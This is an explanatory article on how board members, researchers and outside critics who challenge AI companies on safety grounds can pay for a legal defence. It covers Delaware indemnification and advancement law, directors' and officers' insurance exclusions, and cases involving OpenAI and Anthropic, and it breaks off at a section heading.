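# Who pays when AI safety dissenters face legal action: indemnification, insurance, defence funds and anti-SLAPP laws

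## How legal costs put pressure on people who challenge AI companies

People who oppose an AI developer on safety or governance grounds sometimes end up in a legal dispute with it. They have to pay lawyers from the first weeks, but a court may take years to decide the case. Several arrangements can cover these costs in the meantime or repay them later: companies promise to cover their directors, insurers sell policies, some statutes make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's lawyers, and donors finance legal defence funds. Lawmakers and companies designed most of these for other people, before there was much of an AI industry, and they often suit critics of AI companies poorly. The relevant law is mainly American, especially that of Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, and of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

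### Who the dissenters are and what they may face

A dissenter here is a board member, researcher or outside critic who opposes an AI developer on safety grounds. Board members vote on the company's direction and can dismiss its chief executive. Researchers study its models as employees or outside testers. Outside critics (journalists, academics, campaigners, small nonprofits) have no role in the company and usually no contract with it.

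A director's main legal risk is being sued for breach of duty. Directors owe their company a duty of care, which roughly means making informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests above their own. If a director votes to remove a popular chief executive or hold back a product, the company may sue, claiming that the vote broke one of those duties. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the same ground in the company's name.

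Employees usually face legal risk because of an agreement they signed. A confidentiality agreement restricts what they may disclose, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company at all. The company can sue for breach of either contract. Trade-secret law can also bind people who signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to guard.

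Companies can name individuals in trade-secret suits. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware business io Products and two former Apple employees over confidential information, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports OpenAI's allegation that one of its own former employees gave Apple files about an unreleased product. None of these people is a dissenter, but a company could make much the same claim against a researcher who gave internal safety documents to a newspaper.

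Outside critics mostly have to worry about defamation, meaning a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Truth is a defence, but proving it can take a lot of a lawyer's time. Outside testers also have to worry about breach of contract, because the terms of service they often accept to use a company's models are a contract.

Dissenters can face legal costs without being sued in court. Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator with very limited rights of appeal. A company that is already in a lawsuit with someone else can also serve a dissenter with a non-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case. The recipient is not accused of anything but still needs a lawyer to work out what to hand over and what to contest.

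### When the money goes out

An American civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. In federal court, the defendant ordinarily has 21 days after receiving it to respond. Legal bills therefore start almost at once, as a lawyer reads the complaint, tells the client which messages and files to preserve, and chooses a response.

A defendant's usual first response to a lawsuit is a motion to dismiss. The defendant argues that the law would give the plaintiff no remedy even if every alleged fact were true, and the judge decides largely from the written filings. This is the cheapest way out of a lawsuit, but it is still expensive in a large case. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI's engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed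 the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. On 15 June she dismissed the revised complaint for good, finding that it described at most the passive receipt of information. OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal expenses for a case that never reached a jury (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

An individual would hire fewer and cheaper lawyers than OpenAI did. But the plaintiff would still control part of the workload, because whenever it rewrites its complaint, someone has to pay lawyers to rewrite the defence.

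If the motion fails, the case moves into discovery, in which the sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery typically accounts for most of the cost of a case. Lawyers read through years of email and chat logs to work out what they must hand over and what they can withhold as confidential legal advice. They also prepare for depositions, which are sworn interviews outside court. The federal rules let each side take ten depositions of up to seven hours each, and more if the other side agrees or the judge permits it. A rich plaintiff can easily afford to use the whole allowance and ask for more.

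After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Without such a ruling, the case goes to trial, which is shorter than discovery but occupies a team of lawyers full time. The loser may then appeal, and the winner must pay to defend the judgment. xAI gave notice of its appeal hours before OpenAI filed its request for fees.

The length of these cases varies widely. Trade-secret cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, a little over three years, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. Cases that end before trial tend to be shorter. About 65% of trade-secret cases in the same period probably ended in a settlement, a lower rate than in other civil litigation.

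### The American rule, and why a likely winner may give up

United States courts follow the American rule by default, so each side pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. In England and most of continental Europe, the loser by default pays at least part of the winner's costs. Americans can agree to different terms by contract, and legislatures have written many exceptions to the rule. Making one side pay the other's lawyers is called fee shifting. The federal trade-secrets statute allows it when a company brought its claim in bad faith, and a request for fees like OpenAI's against xAI needs an exception of that kind to succeed.

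A good reason for the rule is that a person of modest means can sue a large company without risking having to pay the company's legal fees as well as their own. This helps a researcher who sues over a dismissal, but not one whom the company sues, who must pay the whole cost of their defence even if they win completely.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which directs people inside AI companies to legal and financial help, has published one of the few figures for what an individual might pay. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* gives a common range of $20,000 to $200,000 for legal fees in retaliation cases, meaning disputes over an employer's punishment of someone who spoke up. The range is a rough guide because AIWI does not break it down by stage, and it covers retaliation cases rather than defamation or trade-secret suits. It also excludes other losses AIWI lists, including relocation,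 mental health care and annual income that averages 7–10% lower.

Suppose, then, that a company sues a dissenter who has $150,000 in savings. The defence will cost $200,000, the top of AIWI's range, spread evenly over two years. The dissenter has a 90% chance of winning, and will owe $500,000 after a loss. All the numbers except the defence cost are invented, but none is outlandish. The expected cost of fighting, meaning the average over many such cases, is the certain legal bill plus the 10% risk of the judgment:

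$$\$200{,}000 + 0.10 \times \$500{,}000 = \$250{,}000$$

That is $100,000 more than the dissenter has, in a case they will very probably win. Even if they were certain to win, the expected cost would fall only to $200,000, which they still couldn't afford.

At $200,000 over 24 months, legal fees average about $8,300 a month, so the dissenter's savings run out after 18 months, six months before the verdict. (Real bills are higher during discovery and before trial, which would shift that date somewhat.) Spending another $50,000 on fees to finish the case would be well worth it, because the dissenter would have a 90% chance of owing nothing, while giving up the defence would probably mean a judgment for the full $500,000. But the dissenter would have no cash left to pay those fees.

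People who are sued cannot borrow against a likely win, because a successful defendant normally receives no money. For the same reason, they cannot normally hire a lawyer on contingency, which means for a share of whatever the client recovers. AIWI notes that whistleblowers with clear claims under certain federal programmes can find lawyers on those terms, for 15–30% of what the government recovers.

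Suppose that in the first month the company offers to drop the suit if the dissenter retracts the criticism and keeps quiet. Accepting costs no money, while refusing has an expected cost of $250,000. Plenty of people would accept, even if they were sure they were right, and the company would get the retraction and silence it wanted without a judge considering the merits. The sums are small for the company. OpenAI's claimed expenses in the xAI case alone are more than five times the dissenter's defence budget.

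A right to recover fees after winning would greatly reduce the dissenter's expected cost. If the court ordered the company to repay the full $200,000, the dissenter would bear that bill only after a loss, and the expected cost would drop to 10% of $700,000, or $70,000. The dissenter's savings would still run out in month 18. Repayment is worth much less to someone who cannot last until the end of the case, so the date on which a protection pays out matters about as much as the amount.

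The $150,000 figure is a guess at what a mid-career researcher or critic might have in savings. Some insiders are far wealthier and don't face this problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and former board member, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

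### Musk v. OpenAI

Sutskever was giving evidence in a lawsuit that Musk began in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman; Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, alleged that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. According to a court filing from OpenAI (2026), he pleaded 26 claims, of which four remained for trial against the OpenAI defendants: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. He sought $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling in January 2026 that sent the case to a jury.

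After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had done what Musk alleged. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a post in which Musk promised to appeal. Parts of the dispute continued after the verdict, and on 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and for every claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

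Musk is an awkward example of a dissenter because he owns a competitor and can afford any lawyer. His lawsuit against OpenAI matters more here for its effect on other people. OpenAI used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised the company, and witnesses had to testify about the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

### The protections

The table shows who pays under each arrangement, when the money arrives and what it covers. Some of the terms are easy to confuse. Indemnification and advancement often appear in the same company document, but only advancement pays while the case is still running. Exculpation, a clause in a company's charter, does not cover legal fees.

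| Protection | Who pays | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnification | The organisation that the person served | Usually after the outcome, if the person meets the legal standard | Legal costs and, in some cases, settlements or damages |
| Advancement | The same organisation | As bills fall due, against a promise to repay if it later refuses indemnification | Legal costs only |
| Exculpation | Nobody | When a court applies the charter clause | Removes liability for certain damages |
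| Directors' and officers' insurance | An insurer, under a policy that the organisation bought | Usually during the case, subject to the policy's exclusions | Defence costs, settlements and damages |
| Side A cover (part of the same policy) | The insurer, directly to the individual | When the organisation cannot or will not pay | The individual's defence costs and losses |
| Employer-paid defence | The employer | During the case or afterwards, depending on the contract and state law | Costs of claims that arise from the employee's work |
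| Fee award under a whistleblower law | The losing employer | After the worker wins | The worker's reasonable legal fees |
| Safe harbour | Nobody | Before any dispute, through a law or a company's commitment | Rules out legal action against people who keep to stated rules |
| Anti-SLAPP law (against suits whose main use is to burden a speaker on a public matter) | The losing plaintiff | After an early dismissal | Usually the defendant's legal fees |
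| Legal defence fund | A third party, often with donors' money | Before, during or after a case, at the fund's discretion | Lawyers and court costs; some funds also cover living or security costs |

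## Indemnification and advancement for board members

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs whether either company can, or must, pay a director's lawyers. Most of section 145 of the state's General Corporation Law only permits companies to pay, but a company can promise more in its charter, in its bylaws (internal rules that rank below the charter) or in a contract with the director. Such a promise matters most to a director who has fallen out with the board, which might otherwise choose not to pay.

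### How section 145 works

Subsection (a) of Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) covers lawsuits by outsiders, such as a customer or a regulator. The company may repay a director's legal expenses, judgments, fines and settlements if the director acted in good faith. The case must have arisen "by reason of the fact" that the person was a director, officer, employee or agent of the company, or served another organisation at its request.

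Subsection (b) covers lawsuits by the company itself and derivative suits, in which shareholders sue in the company's name. A new board that sued a former director would bring this kind of case. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company may repay the director's legal expenses but not a judgment. Repaying a judgment would return the money that the company had just won. If the court holds the director liable to the company, the company can't repay the legal expenses either, unless the court decides that repayment would be fair.

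Both subsections leave the decision to the company, case by case, but subsection (c) requires a company to repay the legal expenses of a present or former director who succeeds "on the merits or otherwise". Reed Smith's *Indemnification and advancement* (2020) describes this as the minimum, which companies can widen. The words "or otherwise" help defendants a lot. A director who wins because the plaintiff sued too late, as happened in Musk's case against OpenAI, has succeeded even though nobody ruled on the director's conduct. Directors who pay to settle generally don't qualify for this mandatory repayment.

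Subsection (e) allows advancement to a current director who signs an undertaking (a promise to repay). For former directors, the company may advance money "upon such terms and conditions, if any, as the corporation deems appropriate", as quoted in a 2021 company filing on CapEdge. A friendly board could therefore require nothing from a former director, while a hostile one could require a mortgage on their house, unless a bylaw or contract already fixes the terms.

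Subsection (f) lets companies grant rights beyond those in the statute, and since 2009 it has limited their power to take rights away. Subsection (k) sends disputes to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which sits without a jury. The court can decide advancement claims summarily, meaning quickly and mostly on documents. A decision usually takes months, while the lawsuit whose legal bills are in dispute may take years.

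### The good-faith test and who applies it

To qualify for indemnification under (a) or (b), a director must have acted in good faith and in a way they reasonably believed to be "in or not opposed to" the company's best interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to believe their conduct was unlawful. Losing or settling a case does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith.

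The test concerns what the director believed and whether that belief was reasonable, so a director who turns out to be wrong can still pass. Someone who reads worrying test results, takes advice and votes to delay a model should pass even if the delay costs the company billions and the worry proves groundless. A director who secretly gives the same results to a newspaper is in a weaker position. They could argue that publicity was not opposed to the company's interests, but the people they would have to persuade probably disagree.

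Section 145 lets only people with some distance from the case decide whether a sitting director acted in good faith: directors who are not parties to it, a committee of those directors, an independent lawyer who gives a written opinion, or the shareholders. The statute names no decision-maker for a former director, so the new board can make the decision itself, even if the former director is its opponent.

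A director does not always depend on that judgment. If a bylaw or contract makes indemnification compulsory, the director can challenge a refusal in the Court of Chancery, which makes its own finding. A director can also receive advancement without first passing the good-faith test, because the company pays as the case proceeds and good faith is considered at the end. The test does not apply to reimbursement after a successful defence.

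### Indemnification, advancement and exculpation

Suppose an investor sues a director personally, claiming that she misled him about a product's launch date, and after two years she settles for $300,000. The company indemnifies her if it then reimburses her for the settlement and her legal bills.

Under advancement, a company might pay a former director's legal bills while suing him over his vote to dismiss the chief executive. If his lawyer's first monthly bill is $8,000, the company pays it while the case continues. If he loses, he may have to repay that $8,000 and every later payment.

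Suppose shareholders bring a derivative suit alleging that the directors fired the chief executive carelessly, without reading the evidence. If the charter contains an exculpation clause, the judge can throw out the claim for damages even if the directors were careless. Unlike indemnification, though, exculpation doesn't pay the lawyers who write the motion to dismiss.

Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986, under section 102(b)(7) of the same law. The bill's official synopsis, in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), describes the change as a response to changes in the market for directors' liability insurance. A clause can remove a director's liability for damages to the company and its shareholders for a breach of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Plaintiffs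 therefore tend to allege disloyalty. A complaint against a safety-minded director might claim that she wanted to help a rival laboratory, or that she put loyalty to a movement ahead of the company.

### When the company paying the lawyers is also the plaintiff

Most of these rules get little use until control of a board changes. Suppose a director opposes a model's release and loses her seat, and the new board then sues her for breach of duty. She asks the company to pay for her defence. Its directors believe she harmed the company, and paying would make their own lawsuit harder to win.

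Troy Corporation's bylaws promised advancement to current and former directors. William Bohnen, whom a major investor had chosen for the board, resigned in February 2005 for health reasons, as Perkins Coie recounts. The board later deleted the word "former" from the bylaw. Troy then accused Bohnen and a sitting director, Richard Schoon, of breaching their duties. It first tried to raise the accusations in Schoon's suit to inspect the company's records, then filed a separate suit when the court refused to allow that, according to Potter Anderson's *Schoon v. Troy*.

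Schoon and Bohnen both asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to order advancement in *Schoon v. Troy Corp.* (2008). Schoon won and Bohnen lost. Bohnen relied on a 1992 case in which a company tried and failed to cut off a former director's advancement in the middle of a lawsuit. *Delaware Court Upholds Bylaw Amendment that Cuts Off Advancement Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) explains that the court rejected his argument because the right vested, meaning it became safe from repeal, only when a claim triggered the company's duty to pay. Troy had changed its bylaw before making any claim against Bohnen. A board could therefore wait for a critic to leave, remove the protection and then sue.

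Delaware's legislature amended subsection (f), effective 1 August 2009, to stop companies from removing a director's right by changing the charter or bylaws after the act that gave rise to the case, as JD Supra reports. The right is therefore protected from the date of the director's vote, even if the lawsuit comes later. A company can still withdraw the right if the provision in force at the time of the act expressly allowed it to, so a new director needs to look for that wording.

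The amendment has two gaps. It preserves whatever right the director had, which may be no more than a right to ask. And a board that sees a confrontation coming can still cut back the bylaw beforehand, leaving the director unprotected for votes after the change. A separate contract avoids the second problem. It may be safer than a charter or bylaw because the company cannot amend it without the director's approval, according to the commentary in *Indemnification Agreement* (2020), a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, an American investors' trade body. A contract can also require what section 145 only permits.

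#### Excuses for not paying

Companies sometimes refuse to pay even when their bylaws require it. Homestore, an online property company, refused to advance money to Peter Tafeen, a former executive, when he faced investigations and lawsuits over its accounts. It argued, among other things, that he had put much of his wealth into a house in Florida, where the law shields homes from most creditors, to avoid honouring his promise to repay. The Court of Chancery held a trial on this claim and found it unproven.

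In *Homestore v. Tafeen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order to pay. It treated advancement as a separate right that does not depend on eventual entitlement to indemnification, so the alleged wrongdoing was no reason to withhold it. A case also counts as arising "by reason of the fact" of someone's position if it is causally connected to their official role, whatever their motive. A company therefore cannot avoid advancing money to a dissenting director just by claiming that the director's safety concerns were a cover for ambition or a grudge. Still, Tafeen had to go through a trial and an appeal to collect money he needed for a different case.

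In *Stifel v. Cochran* (2002), a former director and officer of a brokerage sued its parent company for indemnification. The Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who wins such a suit can also recover the cost of bringing it, known as "fees on fees". Otherwise a company could wear people down until they gave up the original claim. However, companies may exclude fees on fees in their bylaws, and the money comes only after a win. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 145* also reports a Chancery ruling that fees on fees do not begin to accrue until the person has submitted any required undertaking, so a director has reason to sign it and send it with the first request for payment.

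The court did not make the parent pay for all of Cochran's defence. It excluded the brokerage's claims that he owed money under his employment contract and a loan, because those claims came from his personal agreements rather than his office. A company that sues a former director for breaking a non-disparagement agreement could make the same argument. The Court of Chancery has ruled both ways on confidentiality claims. In *Brown v. LiveOps* (2006), it ordered advancement for claims about information that a former officer had learned through his position. In *Lieberman v. Electrolytic Ozone* (2015), it refused advancement for claims that former officers had broken agreements after leaving. A director who votes against a release and later criticises it in an interview may therefore be covered for claims about the vote but not for claims about the interview.

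Help from a third party can also complicate a claim. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Decisions Denying Indemnification Rights* describes *Levy v. HLI Operating Co.*, in which several former directors lost a claim for indemnification because the investment fund they represented on the board had already paid. No contract settled whether the fund or the company should pay first. *Schoon* limited this to cases where the third party had to pay, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Limits Advancement Rights Upon Bylaw Amendment*. A donor who voluntarily helps a dissenting director therefore probably leaves the claim against the company intact, but one who signs a binding promise to cover the bills might accidentally relieve the company of its duty.

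### OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation

Section 145 also applies to nonprofits, but a charity has no shareholders to bring derivative suits. The likely plaintiffs are the charity itself and the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished more than a year of scrutiny of OpenAI's plan to restructure (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). An attorney general would have little reason to sue a director for taking the charity's safety mission too seriously, but the charity's own board might do so under new leadership.

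OpenAI's original bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, gave directors weak protection. The bylaws appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator. Under them, the company "may" indemnify directors and officers and "may" advance their expenses as incurred, in return for an undertaking to repay them if required. The same article calls it the company's policy to indemnify people to the fullest extent the law permits. A director could argue that this policy turns "may" into "must", but the policy sentence does not mention advancement, and a court would probably give more weight to the repeated "may".

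Some of OpenAI's other terms were generous. They covered informal inquiries as well as lawsuits, and included people involved only as witnesses, whom section 145(a) leaves out. They also formed a contract with each director, and no later repeal could reduce a director's protection for earlier acts. This ruled out the manoeuvre in *Schoon*, although the protected terms mostly left payment to the board's discretion.

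The people who held that discretion could also remove a director. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and only the members could elect directors, remove them with or without cause and amend the bylaws. For a nonprofit, "shareholders" in section 145 means "members", so asking the shareholders whether a director had acted in good faith would also have meant asking the board. The bylaws also barred indemnification for a case that a director had started unless the board had authorised it, so a director who sued to get her seat back without that authorisation would have had to pay her own legal costs.

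The OpenAI nonprofit's original 2015 charter, its certificate of incorporation, contained no exculpation clause. OpenAI could have changed its charter and bylaws later, so the protection these documents gave the directors who tried to dismiss Altman in 2023 depended on the versions in force at the time. The federal Volunteer Protection Act also gives unpaid directors of charities some protection against claims of ordinary negligence, but not when the charity itself is suing.

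Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter and must weigh that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. At the time, the same people sat on both boards with one exception. Someone who serves on both could be indemnified by either organisation, and should get a promise of indemnification from each and a rule on which pays first.

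A dissenting director at a public benefit corporation can meet the good-faith test more easily. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, striking the wrong balance between profit and public purpose is not in itself bad faith for the purposes of exculpation or section 145, provided the director has no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise. OpenAI's directors have stronger protection on safety and security issues, where the company's charter requires them to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). If investors sued over a delayed release, a director could cite that clause as her reason for ignoring their losses. It would strengthen her defence and her claim to have acted in the company's interests, but it would not oblige anyone to pay her lawyers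 while the case was running.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Listing widened the group of people who can sue its directors over the balance between profit and purpose. Shareholders bringing such a suit must together own at least 2% of the shares in an unlisted public benefit corporation, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. Many investors could now put together $2 million of Anthropic's shares, while few owned 2% of the company before it listed.

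Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the exhibits to Anthropic's share-offering documents include an indemnification contract. A contract gives a director more security than a bylaw alone, and the standard contracts at listed American companies require advancement. How much Anthropic's contract would help a dissenter depends on its terms, particularly those covering directors who have left and lawsuits brought by the company itself.

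Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees that the company set up to keep it to its public purpose. Through a special class of shares, the trustees elect and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. A trustee could therefore be a dissenter, for example by replacing directors who wanted to release a model too early. Trustees can also face lawsuits. According to lawyers who described the Trust in 2023, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake, to enforce it.

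Section 145's compulsory repayment of legal costs after a successful defence does not cover the trustees, because they are not directors or officers of Anthropic. The company could still choose to indemnify them on the theory that they serve a trust at its request. That theory is plausible for the first trustees, whom Anthropic's board selected, but weaker for successors, whom other trustees choose.

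Trustees can ordinarily recover their proper expenses from the trust's own property. But this trust's property is a class of shares with no economic rights (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so it cannot cover legal fees. The trustees therefore need Anthropic, which may be the party suing them, to promise to pay their expenses. Anthropic must also be unable to revise that promise without their consent, since the 2009 amendment protects rights in a charter or bylaw but not in a trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that power extends to the trust agreement, they might be able to change any payment terms that exist only there.

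### What a contract is worth in money

The dissenter in the earlier calculation has $150,000 in savings and faces a $200,000 defence spread over 24 months. She has a 90% chance of winning and would owe a $500,000 judgment if she lost. Suppose now that she is a former director and the company is suing her for breach of duty.

If her contract requires advancement, the company pays her legal bills of about $8,300 a month, and her savings stay at $150,000 during the case. She owes nothing if she wins, but if she loses she must repay the $200,000 advanced and pay the judgment, which the company cannot cover in a suit it brought itself. With a 10% chance of owing $700,000, her expected cost is $70,000.

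Now suppose she has only a bylaw under which the company "may" pay, and the new board declines. Subsection (c) still obliges the company to repay all $200,000 if she wins, so, like the earlier dissenter, she can recover her fees after winning. Her expected cost is also $70,000, but her savings run out after 18 months. If she then stops defending herself, she will have spent $150,000 and will probably owe another $500,000, bringing her loss to $650,000 in a case she had a 90% chance of winning.

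She is in a slightly better position than an ordinary defendant because a win would bring her $200,000, so a law firm might agree to wait for part of its fee. It is hard to predict whether one would do so for a director fighting a very rich company.

Even with a good contract, the company can also delay payment. If the company ignores the contract and she has to spend $60,000 (an invented figure) on an enforcement suit, she has $90,000 left for the main case, enough for almost 11 months. If the Court of Chancery rules after six months, she will have spent $110,000 and can recover all of it, including the fees on fees. If an appeal delays payment for a year, she runs out of money.

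### Clauses to ask for

A prospective director should settle these terms before joining, while the company still wants something from her. The most useful ones for a likely dissenter would be:

- The company "shall" indemnify her and "shall" advance her expenses, within a fixed period such as 20 days after each bill. The duty continues after she leaves the board and applies even if the company is the plaintiff.
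- Nobody can change the contract without her written consent. It also binds any company that takes over the business.
- Her own signature on the undertaking is enough. She doesn't have to provide security or show that she could repay the money, which would prevent a repeat of Homestore's argument about the house.
- The company must presume that she acted in good faith and bears the burden of proving otherwise. If control of the board has changed, an independent lawyer whom she approves makes the decision.
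- Cover extends to subpoenas, interviews with regulators and internal investigations, as well as to counterclaims that she has to bring as part of her defence.
- Cover includes claims under confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements when they concern her work on the board. Companies may resist this one, because it means paying for the defence of someone they accuse of leaking.
- The company pays the cost of enforcing the contract as she incurs it, and she returns the money if she loses. This would have kept the director in the calculation solvent during a long appeal.
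- The company pays first, ahead of any donor, employer or investor who offers to help.
- She can choose her own lawyer. A firm that also represents the company or the other directors may be unable to argue that they were wrong.
- The company keeps directors' and officers' insurance in force for at least six years after she leaves, for losses that it cannot or will not pay itself.

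## Directors' and officers' insurance and its exclusions

A director whose company won't pay her legal fees may still be covered by insurance. Large companies usually buy directors' and officers' insurance, and section 145 lets a Delaware company buy it even for losses the company could not legally repay itself. The insurer is neutral in the dispute between the director and the board, but the company chose and negotiated the policy, and a standard exclusion removes cover when a company sues its own director.

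### How a policy is built

Most policies have three parts. Side A pays individuals when the company does not. Side B repays the company for indemnifying them. Side C covers the company's own liability, though a 2012 form from the insurer Arch limits this to claims about the company's shares and other securities. The three parts normally share one limit on the total the insurer will pay, and defence costs count towards it.

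The retention, like the excess on a car policy, is the first part of each claim, which the company pays before the insurance starts. For a big company it can be millions of dollars, so a hostile board could keep a director's insurance from starting by refusing to pay her early bills. Under Arch's form, if the company refuses in writing to pay, or has not paid 60 days after the director's request, the insurer pays from the first dollar and recovers the retention from the company.

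These policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims first made while the policy is in force, even if the conduct came earlier. If someone sues a director in 2028 over a vote she cast in 2026, she needs the 2028 policy. Insurers treat related claims as a single claim, made on the date of the first one. A company that expects a claim can also report the circumstances to its current insurer, and any later lawsuit over them then falls under the current policy.

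Under Arch's form, the director hires her own lawyers but needs the insurer's written consent before incurring costs. The insurer pays the bills as they come in, and she must repay the money if the policy turns out not to cover the claim. Arch also pays for a director's response to a subpoena about her work for the company, but only the costs incurred after she reports it. Travelers' *Investment Advisers and Funds Private Company Directors and Officers Liability Coverage* (2016), a form for investment firms, covers a subpoena only when it comes from a formal government investigation. A director whom Musk's lawyers had called as a witness against OpenAI could have claimed under Arch's form but probably not under Travelers'.

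### How one dispute can exhaust the limit

Suppose a company has a $10 million policy, and investors sue the company and all seven of its directors. Five directors share a law firm that charges $250,000 a month. The other two opposed the majority, so each hires a separate firm at $100,000 a month. The company's own defence costs $300,000 a month. (These figures are invented.) Once the company has met its retention, the insurer pays:

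$$\$250{,}000 + 2 \times \$100{,}000 + \$300{,}000 = \$750{,}000 \text{ a month}$$

The $10 million lasts a little over 13 months. A case that takes three years would still be in discovery then, and no insurance money would be left for a settlement. The company could keep paying for the five directors it supports, but the two dissenters would each have to pay $100,000 a month themselves.

If the bills exceed what remains of the limit, Arch's form requires the insurer to pay Side A losses first, which puts individuals ahead of the company. However, the form does not rank one director above another, and the insurer need not hold money back for other directors' later bills. If the five majority directors settled after six months, when $5.5 million remained, the insurer could spend all of it on their settlement. The company's board can ask the insurer to hold back money owed to the company, to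 leave more for individuals, but the dissenters don't control the board.

Policy limits do run out. Chubb's *Sample Side A Claim Payments* (2020), the insurer's list of real payouts, includes a bankrupt company where defence costs used up the entire main policy. At another company, an investigation and lawsuit by the federal securities regulator exhausted the main policies, and insurers on separate Side A policies then advanced $4.25 million for the defence.

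### The exclusions that matter to a dissenter

#### Insured versus insured

The insured-versus-insured exclusion removes cover when one insured party sues another. Insurers introduced it after several companies sued their own directors and collected on the policy, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. Without it, a company that lost money on a bad decision could sue the directors responsible, who might not fight hard, and pass the loss to the insurer. The exclusion usually also applies when a company sues an insured dissenter, even though the two are unlikely to be colluding.

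Travelers excludes any claim "brought or maintained by, or on behalf of, an Insured". Arch excludes only claims by or on behalf of an organisation, so a director does not lose her cover when another director sues her.

The usual exceptions are easy to misread because they depend on who is suing. Travelers restores cover when the plaintiff is a former insider who left at least two years ago and sues without the company's help. Nationwide's *Primary scope of coverage* sets the period at four years. This kind of exception helps people whom a departed dissenter sues, but not a dissenter whom the company sues, however long ago she left.

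Travelers also covers derivative suits, unless a current director or officer, or one who served in the past two years, actively helped the shareholders. If a dissenter briefed the shareholders' lawyers, the whole board could therefore lose its cover, including the dissenter if she were a defendant. Travelers does not count whistleblowing alone as active help. Like the exception for former insiders, this protects the cover of the people a whistleblower accuses, but it would not fund her own defence if the company sued her. Under Arch's form, cover is lost only if the chief executive, chief financial officer or chief legal officer helps, so any other director could talk to the shareholders' lawyers without affecting anyone's insurance.

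Courts have applied the exclusion to disputes among company leaders. In *Abboud v. National Union* (2017), a chief executive sued his company and four of its managers, alleging that they were trying to remove him, and they countersued. A New Jersey appeals court held that the policy did not cover him for the counterclaims, according to the law firm Wiley's *Insured vs. Insured Exclusion Bars Coverage for Claim Brought by Insured*. The result can differ when only some of the plaintiffs are insiders. Wiley's *Insured v. Insured Exclusion Does Not Apply to Defense of Claim* (2009) describes a federal case in California in which a company's chairman and several outsiders sued the company together, and the insurer had to defend the whole suit.

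#### Misconduct and criticism

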